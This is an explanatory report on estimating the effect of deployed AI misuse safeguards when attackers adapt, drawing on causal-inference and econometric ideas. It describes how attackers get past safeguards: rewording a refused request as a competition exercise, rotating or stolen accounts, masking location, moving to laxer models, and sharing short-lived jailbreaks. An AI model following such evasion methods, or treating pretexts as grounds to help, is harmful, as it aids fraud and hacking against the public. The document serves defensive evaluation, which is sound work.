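# Measuring the effect of deployed AI safeguards when attackers adapt

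## What is being measured: safeguards, misuse and an effect that changes

Companies that offer AI systems to the public use safeguards to limit misuse, which is the use of an AI system for a purpose that its provider or the law forbids. A provider may train its model to refuse certain requests, scan conversations for signs of fraud or hacking, close the accounts of people who break its rules, or ask new users to prove who they are. Measuring a safeguard's effect means finding out how much misuse it prevents. This is a problem in impact evaluation, the part of statistics and social science that estimates what a policy or programme has changed.

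The effect of a policy is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Safeguards are harder still to evaluate because attackers (here, anyone who tries to misuse a system, skilled or not) notice them and change what they do. A safeguard's effect in the month of launch may therefore be quite different from its effect three months later. Little evidence has been published on either. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of AI risks, lists the limited evidence on how safeguards perform across real uses as a key challenge for policymakers. Its predecessor, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), pointed to the same gap and noted that attackers keep changing their methods while developers build safeguards.

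### Kinds of safeguard

Some safeguards are applied while a company is developing a model. The company can remove dangerous material from the training data, or train the model to decline requests for, say, malware. Other safeguards act on live traffic. A filter reads the user's request or the model's answer and blocks what it flags. It is usually a classifier, a separate program that sorts text into permitted and forbidden. Some providers also run probes, small detectors that read the model's internal activity rather than its words. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, updated its classifiers and extended its probes after studying 832 accounts it had banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026.

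A ban blocks an account rather than a single request. Identity and registration checks happen earlier, when somebody opens the account. Access limits restrict who may use a model or how much they may use it. For example, OpenAI closes its models to users in China, but the two groups of users described in its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) got round that limit by masking their location.

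In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the British government's AI Security Institute uses "misuse safeguards" only for technical measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions from a model. A broader definition that includes bans and identity checks is better for measurement, because attackers face all of these safeguards at once, and when one fails, the others must stop what it missed.

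Failures of these safeguards are also counted in different units. A filter can miss a request, a ban can miss an account, and an identity check can admit a person it should have stopped. The number of requests a provider blocked and accounts it closed therefore doesn't tell readers how much misuse remained. The rest of this report uses the number of successful misuse episodes per month as its outcome. An episode is one completed piece of misuse, however many requests and accounts it took.

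### Five ways attackers respond

Adaptation is any change in attackers' behaviour caused by a safeguard or the expectation of one. The easiest way to adapt is to reword the request. Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, described an attacker who asked Gemini, Google's model, to find weaknesses in a compromised computer system. The model declined. The attacker then presented the task as part of a training competition, got a useful answer, and kept using the same pretext for several weeks. Google later disabled the attacker's assets and strengthened both its classifiers and the model.

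Attackers respond to a ban by replacing the account. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes groups that automate registration, pool many accounts behind one connection and rotate through them, so that losing any single account does little to disrupt them. Others use other people's accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a politically motivated hacking campaign that ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that give a customer's software access to a model. The number of bans is a poor measure of success under these conditions, because many of the closed accounts may belong to the same attacker.

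Attackers can also move to another service. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, read 3,202 discussion threads from a collection of more than 100 million posts on cybercrime forums and chat channels. Many users reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, had lighter restrictions than American ones, and discussion turned towards models that people can run on their own machines, where no provider can update anything. Some attackers don't need to move because they already use several services, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported a growing number of such attackers. Misuse that continues elsewhere because of a safeguard is called displacement and needs to be counted separately.

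Waiting is the hardest response to document, because an attacker who waits leaves no record. Attackers have reason to wait when they face a usage cap or a safeguard they expect the provider to relax. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the closest public case, though the user did not wait. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. At the end of the month the user returned with a status report to polish, which showed that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. For those two weeks, OpenAI's logs would have looked the same whether the user had given up, was waiting, or had gone to another model.

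Finally, attackers learn from each other. A jailbreak is any technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards should refuse. When one person finds a jailbreak and posts it, people who could never have found it use it too. Providers read the same forums. Hughes and colleagues found that after late 2024 working jailbreaks for the mainstream models became hard to find and usually lasted a few days to a week, and they conclude that safeguards do make misuse harder for beginners. Because these jailbreaks are so short-lived, misuse may jump when one circulates and drop when the provider blocks it, several times within a month, and a monthly count averages over these changes.

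Attackers can even adapt before a safeguard is used against them. The Chinese operators in OpenAI's June 2026 case anticipated enforcement against their Facebook accounts and included backup accounts in their written plans.

Cases like these show that each response happens, except for waiting, where they show only that it would be hard to distinguish from the others. They can't show how common each response is. Anthropic says it chose its cases for being notable and novel, not typical. Forum posts can miss methods that work, as Hughes and colleagues acknowledge, because people who find one have reason to keep quiet about it.

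### The counterfactual and the period effect

The counterfactual is the amount of misuse that would have occurred in the same period without the safeguard. Write Y_t(with) for the number of successful episodes in month t when the safeguard is in place, and Y_t(without) for the number in that same month had it been absent. The period effect is the difference:

period effect in month t = Y_t(with) − Y_t(without)

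A negative number means that the safeguard reduced misuse. Menchetti, Cipollini and Mealli (2021), in *Estimating the Causal Effect of an Intervention in a Time Series Setting*, call this number the point effect. They also define a cumulative effect, which is the sum of the point effects up to a chosen date, and a temporal average effect, which is that sum divided by the number of periods. They applied these definitions to a permanent price cut on 707 products in an Italian supermarket chain, but the definitions are not specific to retail.

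Y_t(without) cannot be observed for any period when the filter was running. If the service ran the filter in March, there is no March without the filter to count, and better logging will not produce one. February's count, from before the launch, can stand in for the missing number only on the assumption that nothing else changed between the two months. Every method of estimating an effect is a way of filling in this number, and evaluators should be able to say where theirs came from.

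Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models in the cases it investigated between December 2025 and August 2026. It notes that Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to do harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may well explain the zero, but attackers might also have preferred cheaper or more familiar models, or have gone undetected. The zero alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart. It is an estimate of Y_t(with), and measuring the safeguards' effect also requires an estimate of misuse without them.

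### One filter over four months

The rest of the discussion uses an invented example in which a service would have 1,000 successful misuse episodes every month without a new filter. The provider turns on the filter at the start of month one, and attackers begin to adapt.

| Month | Misuse without the filter | Misuse with the filter | Period effect | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | −800 | 80% |
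| 2 | 1,000 | 350 | −650 | 65% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 500 | −500 | 50% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 600 | −400 | 40% |

Over the four months, the filter prevented 2,350 of 4,000 episodes, an average reduction of about 59%. In month four, the reduction was 40%. A provider that announced "our filter cuts misuse by 59%" in month four would be reporting the average accurately but misleading anyone who wanted to know the filter's current effect.

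The average also depends on when the study ends. If it had ended after two months, the average would have been about 73%. When a safeguard's effect is fading, a short study overstates how well it works over the longer term, and collecting more data from the same two months won't correct that.

### Which effect does the question ask for?

The example holds at least five different effects, and people who disagree about whether a filter works are sometimes only answering different questions.

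An engineer who has just built the filter will want the effect at launch, −800, which shows whether the filter works against attackers who have not yet encountered it. A risk assessor judging how dangerous the service is now needs the current effect, −400, and the number of episodes that still get through, 600. A regulator asking what the public gained over the whole period needs the cumulative effect, −2,350.

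Why the launch effect and the current effect differ matters to the engineer too. *Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation* (2019) splits the effect in a given period into two parts. The instantaneous effect compares a treatment applied for the first time in that period with no treatment at all. The habituation effect compares a treatment that has been running throughout with one applied for the first time in that period, and so isolates what the earlier exposure did. Suppose that a filter first switched on in month four, against attackers who had never met it, would also have cut misuse to 200. Then in month four

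instantaneous effect = 200 − 1,000 = −800

habituation effect = 600 − 200 = +400

and the two add up to the −400 in the table. On these numbers the filter is as good as it ever was, and the whole loss comes from attackers having got used to it. If a fresh filter would have let through 600 as well, the habituation effect would be zero and the engineer should look for a different cause, perhaps a change in the model's output that the filter handles badly. The table alone fits either story.

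Whether to keep the filter is a further question, and the −400 does not answer it. That figure compares month four with a world in which the filter never existed, whereas a provider can only choose between keeping it and switching it off after attackers have lived with it for a while. *Time series experiments and causal estimands* (2017) handles this by defining effects as comparisons between whole histories of treatment. With a filter that may be on or off each month there are 16 possible histories by month four, and the provider lives through one of them. The effect now is

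Y_4(on, on, on, on) − Y_4(off, off, off, off) = 600 − 1,000 = −400

and the effect of keeping the filter rather than removing it at the start of month four is

Y_4(on, on, on, on) − Y_4(on, on, on, off)

By then, some attackers have settled in at another service and would not return at once, so suppose that removing the filter would result in 900 episodes of misuse that month. Keeping it then prevents 300 episodes rather than 400. Removal could also push misuse above 1,000, because attackers who have spent three months improving their methods might do more damage without the filter than they would have done at the beginning. For a future decision, the evaluator has to forecast misuse both with the filter and after its removal.

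*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), on the use of AI in scholarly publishing, argues that sophisticated participants may adapt to a control while ordinary users continue to bear its errors and burden. In the filter example, the benefit halves between months one and four. If the filter wrongly blocks as many harmless requests in month four as in month one, honest users now have twice as many requests blocked for each episode prevented.

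The last of the five effects is that of a policy of updating the filter, rather than of any single version. If the provider retrains the filter at the start of month three and this undoes everything attackers have learned, monthly misuse is 200, 350, 200 and 350 episodes. The policy then prevents 2,900 episodes over the four months, against 2,350 for the filter left alone. A regulator would use the 2,900 to decide whether to require a safeguard at all, and the difference of 550 to decide whether to require updates.

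| Question | Comparison | Answer | Who typically needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect at launch | Month one, filter against no filter | −800 | Engineer |
| Effect now | Month four, filter against never having had one | −400 | Risk assessor |
| Cumulative effect | All four months, filter against no filter | −2,350 | Regulator |
| Keep or remove | Month four, filter kept against filter just removed | −300 | Engineer and risk assessor together |
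| Policy of updating | All four months, retrained filter against no filter | −2,900 | Regulator |

In practice, the data often reflect a policy of revising safeguards as attackers adapt, even when that policy was not the subject of the study. Joyce and Anthropic both report changing their safeguards in response to what attackers did. Menchetti and colleagues assume a single intervention that stays in place once it begins, which fits a price cut better than a regularly revised classifier. Monthly counts from a provider that keeps retraining are not evidence of how long a filter would stay effective if left unchanged. Estimating the effect of a safeguard that reacts to attacks requires different methods.

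### When the counterfactual moves

So far the example has kept the 1,000 fixed for simplicity. The AI Security Institute expects that, during a model's deployment, new methods of evading safeguards will appear and more people will try to use them. New methods increase misuse with the safeguard in place, while more attackers increase it with or without the safeguard and so change the counterfactual.

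Suppose the provider releases a more capable model at the start of month four, and demand rises so that there would be 1,500 successful episodes a month without the filter. The filter stops 40% of them, so misuse with the filter is 900 and the period effect is −600. The filter is preventing more episodes than in month three, when it prevented 500, but a smaller percentage of the total, and the number that get through has nearly doubled. Comparing the 900 with the 1,000 a month from before the filter's launch would give a reduction of 10%, when the true reduction is 40%.

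The counterfactual can also fall. If a free, unrestricted model appears and draws attackers away for reasons unrelated to the filter, misuse without the filter might drop to 700. With 600 episodes still getting through, the effect shrinks to −100, although the provider's dashboard shows the same count as in the original example.

The measured effect of a safeguard also depends on whether a new model would have been released without it. The AI Security Institute describes safety cases, structured arguments in which a developer uses evidence about its safeguards to justify deploying a model. A developer that reasons this way might not have released the more capable model without the filter. Misuse without the filter would then be 1,000, and the combined effect of the filter and the release it made possible would be 900 − 1,000 = −100. If the release is taken as given, the effect is −600. Both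 figures are correct, but they are based on different comparisons. An evaluator who uses the release to predict misuse without the filter assumes, perhaps without noticing, that the release would have happened anyway, since Menchetti and colleagues allow such predictors only where the intervention does not affect them.

### Why a block rate on a fixed test set is something else

Many published figures about safeguards are block rates, not effects in any of these senses. To measure a block rate, an engineer collects a set of harmful requests, runs them through the filter and reports the share it stops. Suppose the filter in the example stops 475 of 500 test requests at launch, or 95%. In month four the engineer repeats the test on the same filter and gets 95% again. Over the same period, successful misuse has tripled from 200 to 600. The score hasn't changed because the test still uses the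 same requests, while attackers have switched to different ones.

The attacker who passed a hacking task off as a competition exercise got what they wanted one message after Gemini refused the original request. A test set containing that original request would have recorded a success for Gemini's safeguards. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) argues for testing whole conversations because a model's refusal of one specific prompt may not capture how people use models in practice. Longer conversations make the test more realistic, and repeated testing by a red team (people or systems authorised to attack the safeguard) also lets the requests change. A fixed test set remains useful for the narrower job of catching an update that breaks something the filter used to do.

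Even a perfectly realistic test would leave out the number of attempts. If each attempt that gets past the filter yields one episode, then

successful misuse = attempts × (1 − block rate)

and with a block rate of 90% on real traffic, 2,000 attempts produce 200 episodes while 6,000 attempts produce 600. The block rate is the same in both months. It can even improve while misuse gets worse, because attackers who try again after every refusal add mostly failures to the record: 12,000 attempts with 600 successes make a block rate of 95%.

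## Check which assumptions the attackers break

To estimate how much misuse there would have been without a safeguard, an evaluator has to make assumptions about how people behave. Standard causal estimation methods assume that the safeguard is one well-defined thing, that one user's outcome doesn't depend on how the provider treats other users, that nobody reacts before the launch, that the population stays much the same, and that past effects are a guide to future ones. These assumptions are often reasonable for a medicine or a price cut, but attackers have reason to break every one of them. The evaluator needs to know which ones they break, because some violations make a safeguard look better than it is and others make it look worse.

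### One name for several safeguards

Consistency is the assumption that a treatment's name refers to one thing. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* defines it more exactly: a person who had a certain treatment has the same outcome they would have had if somebody had assigned it to them. "Starting breastfeeding" doesn't meet this definition, because mothers who start may stop within weeks or carry on for months, and only some supplement, so the name alone doesn't determine the infant's weight.

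"The filter" can also refer to more than one version. Suppose a provider's filter blocks 90% of harmful requests in the provider's own app but only 50% of those that arrive through a cloud reseller, which still runs an older version. If 80% of all traffic goes through the app, the traffic-weighted average is 82%. But if three-quarters of harmful requests come through the reseller, the filter blocks only 60% of harmful requests overall. The 82% is too high because it weights each version by its share of all traffic, which mostly reflects where ordinary users are.

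Attackers look for easier ways in. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three Chinese AI companies that violated Anthropic's terms by using Claude's answers on a huge scale to train their own models. The proxy services that sold them access split the traffic between Anthropic's own interface and third-party cloud platforms. Fraudulent accounts most often came through programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and Anthropic then strengthened verification for those programmes.

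Updates cause a different error. If the provider keeps retraining a filter, the filter's average effect overstates how well any single version would have worked over the same period. The average can also understate how well the newest version works, if that version is the best.

Some differences between versions don't matter. According to *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, consistency requires only that variation in the treatment's form makes no meaningful difference to its effect. An update that makes the filter run faster, for example, is harmless. VanderWeele and Hernán also describe settings where ignoring the versions doesn't lead to a wrong conclusion, and they define effects for a stated mix of versions. An evaluator can define effects this way if the provider logs the version and access route with every request. The mix has to be the one attackers use, which they partly choose.

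### Attackers who share methods and accounts

Most methods also assume no interference, meaning that one user's outcome doesn't depend on whether other users face the safeguard. Paschalidis, Daskalakis and Shah (2026), in *Causal Inference for Sequential Settings under Interference and Latent Confounding*, explain the problem with a vaccine example. If each person's illness depended only on their own characteristics and vaccination, a researcher could compare the average outcomes of vaccinated and unvaccinated people. In reality, a person's risk also depends on how common the disease is among the people they meet, which in turn depends on who else is vaccinated.

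On AI services, accounts that appear to be different users may belong to the same person. Anthropic found that the three campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and in one case a single proxy network ran more than 20,000 at once.

Suppose a service has 1,000 misuse episodes a month, and the provider turns on a filter for a random half of its accounts. The filter stops 400 of the 500 episodes in that half, but operators with accounts in both halves move 300 of those 400 to their unfiltered accounts. The filtered half now has 100 episodes and the unfiltered half has 800. Comparing the two halves gives a reduction of 87.5%, but total misuse has fallen from 1,000 to 900, or 10%. If the provider filtered every account, operators would have no unfiltered accounts to move to, and the reduction might be 80%, which the comparison doesn't measure either.

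Shared methods also make a trial overstate the safeguard's effect. Few people have a reason to look for a way around the filter during a small trial, but everyone does after a full launch, and they can all use a method that one of them posts on a forum. The effect therefore lasts longer in the trial than it will after the launch. Interference can also make a safeguard look less effective than it is. If bans in the treated group frighten people in the comparison group, or help the provider find their accounts, misuse falls in both groups and the difference between them shrinks.

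Interference also makes results look more precise than they are. If 20,000 coordinated accounts all behave alike but an evaluator counts them as independent observations, the standard error will be about 141 times too small (the square root of 20,000). It's better to count operators, as far as the provider can identify them. For example, the accounts linked to DeepSeek, one of the three companies, shared payment methods and had coordinated timing.

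A more general solution, used by Paschalidis and colleagues, is to compare whole treatment histories, as in the choice between keeping and removing a filter, but for every unit at once. Each account has 16 possible histories over four months, so even three accounts have 4,096 possible combinations. The method estimates the difference between any two combinations from the one that occurred. However, it requires knowing which units influence which, and it requires that nobody assigns treatment in response to outcomes. Providers rarely know which units influence which, and they ban accounts in response to what those accounts did.

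### Measures that attackers see coming

Most researchers use "no anticipation" to mean that the decision to introduce a policy, and people's knowledge of the plan, had no effect before the policy started, as Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025) point out in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*. Taken literally, the assumption is that a future treatment doesn't affect past outcomes, which is always true because causes come before their effects.

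This assumption is doubtful when providers announce a new rule in advance, as they often do. Suppose a provider announces in May that it will require identity checks from June. Without the announcement, there would have been 1,000 episodes of misuse in May, and the checks reduce misuse from 1,000 to 600 in June, a reduction of 40%. If attackers hurry to finish their work before the checks begin, May's count might be 1,300, and comparing the two months would give a reduction of 54%. If they leave early instead, May's count might be 800, and the same comparison would give 25%. Some attackers will also use May to open spare accounts, which will make the checks less effective in June, but the effect should grow as those accounts run out.

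The usual remedy is to drop the data from just before the launch and use an earlier baseline. *Bounds for Treatment Effects in the Presence of Anticipatory Behavior* (2021) notes that this works only if anticipation is confined to a fixed period before the policy. Attackers may have heard earlier, through a leak or because another provider had introduced the same checks. The paper instead assumes limits on how many units (here, attackers) reacted early and how strongly, and reports a range for the effect. As a simplified example, suppose that May's count was 1,000, that at most 20% of attackers reacted early, and that those who did changed their activity by at most half. Without early reactions, May's count would have been between 909 and 1,111, so the checks reduced misuse by between 34% and 46%.

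Researchers often plot the estimated effect for each period and take a flat line before the launch as support for their assumptions. *Making Event Study Plots Honest* (2025) calls this an argument from ignorance, since failing to detect an early effect doesn't show that there was none. An early effect on misuse can go undetected because the counts are often small and noisy, or because a rush by some attackers cancels out an early exit by others.

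### When the careless attackers leave first

The population of attackers also changes, and a safeguard can cause this without persuading anyone to behave differently. Suppose 100 attackers each make one attempt a month. Eighty are careless, and the filter blocks 90% of their attempts. Twenty are skilled, and it blocks 20% of theirs. The filter stops 72 + 4 = 76 attempts, or 76%. The provider then bans 70 of the careless attackers and none of the skilled ones. Of the 30 attempts that remain each month, the filter stops 9 + 4 = 13, or 43%.

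An evaluator who saw only the two percentages would probably conclude that attackers had learned to get around the filter. That could also have brought the overall rate to 43%, if nobody had left but the careless attackers had improved until the filter blocked only about 49% of their attempts.

| Situation | Attempts | Blocked | Block rate | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 100 | 76 | 76% | 24 |
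| Bans remove 70 careless attackers | 30 | 13 | 43% | 17 |
| Nobody leaves, careless attackers learn | 100 | 43 | 43% | 57 |

The block rate is 43% in both cases, but 17 episodes succeed in the first and 57 in the second. Misuse has fallen since launch in the first case, and the filter works exactly as it did before. In the second, misuse has more than doubled. A provider that rebuilt its filter because of the 43% block rate would be fixing a problem that exists only in the second case.

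Epidemiologists who study whether vaccine protection wanes call this problem depletion of susceptibles. Lipsitch, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Depletion-of-susceptibles bias in influenza vaccine waning studies*, explain how it arises with a vaccine that reduces but does not eliminate the risk of infection at each exposure. The people most at risk catch influenza early and are then immune for the season. This happens more in the unvaccinated group, so that group's infection rate falls faster and the vaccine's advantage seems to shrink. Bans instead remove people from the group that faces the safeguard. Both look like fading protection when the analyst counts only those still at risk.

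The statistician Miguel Hernán made a related argument about the hazard ratio, which compares how often an event happens in two groups among people who haven't yet had it. According to *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*, his 2010 commentary argued that if people differ in some unobserved susceptibility, the ratio drifts towards "no effect" over time, and a harmful exposure may eventually seem protective. *Biases in COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness studies using cohort design* describes a study that found negative relative effectiveness six months after a COVID-19 booster and attributed this to the immune system. A critic replied that depletion might explain the result.

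The drift isn't always towards zero effect. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* (Dumas and Stensrud, 2025) describes an invented breast cancer trial in which a treatment halves the yearly hazard for half of the patients and does nothing for the rest. The patients it can't help have the higher risk and drop out sooner, so the overall ratio falls from 0.83 in the first year to about 0.78 in the fifth. The treatment seems to improve, although its effect on each kind of patient is constant. Dumas and Stensrud recommend measures based on everyone who started the trial. For the filter, that means counting successful episodes per 100 original attackers, including those who were banned. This figure falls from 24 to 17, which gives the right impression provided that the banned attackers haven't come back under other names or gone to another service.

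*Waning in influenza vaccine effectiveness against influenza A(H1N1)pdm09-associated hospitalization in children* estimated the size of this bias for Hong Kong in the 2012/2013 season. Depletion exaggerated the waning by 5.9 percentage points up to day 270 after vaccination and by 1.3 points up to day 120, and the study concludes that depletion most likely didn't explain the waning. It may not explain a falling block rate either. Bans may well distort block rates more than influenza infections distort vaccine estimates, because bans deliberately remove the attackers who are easily caught, but nobody has published a comparable estimate for an AI service.

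### Data that would tell depletion from learning

Lipsitch and colleagues recommend comparing, on the same calendar date, people vaccinated early with people vaccinated late. If both groups were vaccinated before the influenza season, depletion can't create false waning, and the method understates any real waning. An earlier study with this kind of design found that protection declined by about 16% for every 28 days since vaccination, and the finding held when the researchers included only people vaccinated before the season.

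A provider could compare attackers who first met a filter in January with others who first met it in March, observing both groups in April. The guarantee doesn't carry over to this comparison, because bans have had two more months to remove careless attackers from the January group. The filter therefore blocks a smaller share of those who remain, and its effect appears to fade even if no attacker has learned anything.

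To separate the two explanations, the evaluator needs records that follow each attacker over time:

- an identifier that links all of an operator's accounts, including replacements for banned ones
- the date when the operator first met the filter, and some measure of skill from before that date
- every attempt, with its result and the version of the filter
- the reason the operator disappeared, if known

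If depletion alone explains the fall, each attacker's block rate stays flat while the mix of attackers changes. If attackers are learning, the block rate falls for the same people. When both happen, the evaluator can separate the two effects by applying the new block rates to the original mix. Suppose that after the bans the filter blocks 60% of attempts by the 10 remaining careless attackers and still blocks 20% of attempts by the 20 skilled ones. The overall block rate is then (6 + 4) / 30 = 33%. With the same new rates and the original mix of 80 careless and 20 skilled attackers, it would have been 52%. Of the fall from 76% to 33%, about 24 points therefore come from changed behaviour and 19 from the changed mix.

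This division is still only as accurate as its categories. The ten careless attackers who survived the bans may have been the least careless to begin with, in which case some of the 24 points come from the change in the mix of attackers. It is also easy to mistake an operator who returns on an unlinked account for a newcomer, or to assume that one who has learned to avoid detection has left.

### Why past effects may not predict future ones

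In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised the way governments used statistical models to choose policies. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, describes those models with an equation of the form

y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, θ, e_t)

where y is the state of the economy, x is the policy, e is random disturbance, and θ stands for people's habits of response, such as how much of their income they spend. Economists estimated θ from past data, then kept it fixed while they tried out different policies on the computer. Lucas objected that θ comes from decisions people made under the old policy. It should be written θ(λ), where λ is the rule that the policy follows, because "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models".

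Inflation was the leading example. Past data showed higher output when prices rose unexpectedly fast. In Lucas's model, this happens because sellers see their own price go up and partly mistake a general rise for extra demand for their goods. A government that read the data as a stable trade-off might choose permanently higher inflation to get more output. But sellers would come to expect the higher inflation, stop making this mistake, and produce no more than before.

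Bans can produce the same kind of error. Suppose a provider has varied its monthly bans between 100 and 200, and each extra 100 bans coincided with 50 fewer episodes. A straight-line forecast would be that raising bans from 200 to 1,000 prevents another 400 episodes. At 200 bans, operators replaced lost accounts by hand. At 1,000, automating registration saves them money, and once they have done so, each extra ban costs them almost nothing. The old data don't show this effect because automation wasn't worthwhile in any of those months.

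The forecast in this example is too optimistic, as such forecasts probably usually are when a provider steps up a measure that attackers can learn to evade. But forecasts can also be too pessimistic. When Lucas reworked the estimated effect of an American investment tax credit to account for firms' expectations of future credits, the stimulus was perhaps several times larger than the usual method had suggested. Similarly, attackers who would return to a service after a temporary crackdown might give up on it if they believe a strict rule is permanent.

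A model that tracks monthly misuse closely under the current filter could still be badly wrong about its replacement. Lucas accepted that the models of the time predicted the next few quarters well, but argued that this was no evidence of how well they would predict under a different policy. Evaluators also can't count on attackers to respond slowly. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign by MiniMax, another of the three companies, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. MiniMax was responding to a product rather than a safeguard, but this shows how fast an organised operator can move.

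Lucas thought people's responses to a policy were predictable only when they and the forecasters both understood it as the same settled rule. This condition is hard to meet for safeguards, because providers keep filter rules secret to avoid helping attackers. Attackers still respond, but their responses are harder to forecast. The critique also can't be used to determine how large the shift in θ will be. Keynesian economists questioned whether it explained the unemployment and inflation of the 1970s, and evaluators have to estimate the size of the shift for each safeguard from data.

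### Formal models of people who respond to a rule

Two branches of machine learning try to build the response into the model. Strategic classification describes it as a game. In the version by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, a player called Jury publishes a classifier f that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each input. A player called Contestant, who holds input x, may change it to another input y at a cost c(x, y), and picks the y that makes

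f(y) − c(x, y)

as large as possible. Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so Contestant changes a rejected input only if the change costs less than 2. If the filter rejects a request for malware and the cheapest wording that gets through costs 1.5 in effort and lost usefulness, the attacker rewords it. At a cost of 3, the attacker gives up. Jury should therefore choose a classifier by how it performs after everyone has made their best change.

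Hardt and colleagues tried this on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a cost function meant to reflect the revenue spammers lose when they alter a message. Their classifier did better than a standard one even with a small amount of gaming and significant errors in the assumed costs. They simulated the gaming, so the experiment doesn't show how real spammers would respond.

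The model assumes that responders know the rule and respond to it perfectly. Work in this field also typically assumes that everyone wants the same decision and has the same cost function, which the designer knows (*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, 2025). But the careless and skilled attackers above have very different costs, and a jailbreak posted on a forum can reduce everyone's costs overnight. The assumption that responders know the rule is easier to defend. Hardt and colleagues note that classifiers leak, and that outsiders can often work out the rule from a classifier's decisions.

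*Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* (Bong, 2026) allows some groups to manipulate their scores more easily than others. The paper covers eligibility for programmes such as subsidised credit, where applicants can improve their records without becoming better candidates. Similarly, an attacker can reword a request for malware without changing what it asks for. If the announced cutoff is k, a group able and willing to raise its score by ρ effectively faces a cutoff of k − ρ. In one example, ρ is 0.90 for the group that can manipulate more easily and 0.35 for the other. A common cutoff of 0.90 exactly offsets the first group's manipulation, but the second group then faces an effective cutoff of 0.55 when it should be zero. Likewise, a filter strict enough for skilled attackers would turn away honest users who don't know how to rephrase a request.

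Performative prediction doesn't model individual motives at all. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when an organisation uses a model with parameters θ (here the settings of the model, not Lucas's habits of response). Retraining means choosing the settings that work best on the data produced by the previous ones:

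θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises average loss on D(θ_t)

If retraining eventually returns the same settings, the model is performatively stable. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches this point when the loss function is well behaved and the data change little enough in response to a small change in settings. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to any learning algorithm whose average performance approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. A stable model doesn't necessarily have the lowest loss. In one example, where a prediction shifts the outcome it predicts by an amount that depends on ε, retraining settles at μ/(1 − ε), while the lowest loss is at μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, these are 0.25 and 0.33.

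Strategic classification is a special case of this framework. According to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), the main difference is that performative prediction assumes smooth responses, while strategic classification models specify what people want. A newly discovered jailbreak is not a smooth response. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model produces the same data whenever an organisation deploys it, which is even harder to accept for attackers. In the four-month example, an unchanged filter let through 200 episodes in month one and 600 in month four. For attackers who learn, D would have to depend on both the current filter and the history of earlier ones. Without that change, a proof that retraining settles down is not evidence that a provider's contest with attackers will settle down.

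### Assumptions, biases and warning signs

In the table, "overstates" means that the estimate makes the safeguard look more effective than it is.

| Assumption | How attackers or providers break it | Direction of bias | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguard is one well-defined thing | Attackers seek out the weakest version; the provider updates the filter during the study | Overstates if weighted by ordinary traffic; overstates how long one version lasts; may understate the newest version | Block rates differ by version or access route |
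| No interference | Operators move work between accounts and share methods; bans deter or expose people in the comparison group | Overstates when misuse moves into the comparison group; understates when deterrence or detection spreads to it | Misuse in the comparison group jumps or drops at launch; accounts share payment details or timing |
| No anticipation | Attackers rush to finish, or leave, before an announced measure starts | Overstates after a rush; understates after an early exit | Misuse or new registrations change between announcement and launch |
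| Stable population | Bans remove careless attackers first | Exaggerates fading; understates the current effect if only remaining attackers count | The block rate and the number of successful episodes fall together |
| Past effects predict future ones | Attackers choose new methods once a new policy makes them worthwhile | Usually overstates a stepped-up measure; may understate a lasting rule | The planned measure is outside the range the provider has tried; forecasts fail after each change of policy |

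## Measure misuse when attackers try to hide it

The examples so far have treated the monthly number of misuse episodes as known, but providers only have records of what their safeguards caught, and attackers try to stay out of those records. A difference in bans or flags between two months may therefore reflect how well attackers hid rather than a change in misuse. A better estimate needs a second measurement that doesn't depend on the safeguard, and a correction for the detector's mistakes.

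### What a count of bans contains

Apart from mistaken bans, the number of bans in a period is a product of three quantities:

bans = accounts engaged in misuse × share the provider detects × share of those it bans

The number of bans can rise because misuse grew or because detection or enforcement improved. If 10,000 accounts are misusing a service, and the provider detects 40% of them and bans half of those it detects, it bans 2,000 and leaves 8,000 running. Bans double to 4,000 if the number of misusing accounts doubles, if detection rises to 80%, or if the provider starts to ban every account it detects. The number of misusing accounts still running rises to 16,000 in the first case and falls to 6,000 in the other two. Counts of blocks and flags have the same weakness.

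Anthropic reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 (*Platform Security*, 2025) and 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025). It reported 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, January 2026) and, in July 2026, 11.4 million for the first half of that year.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
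|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
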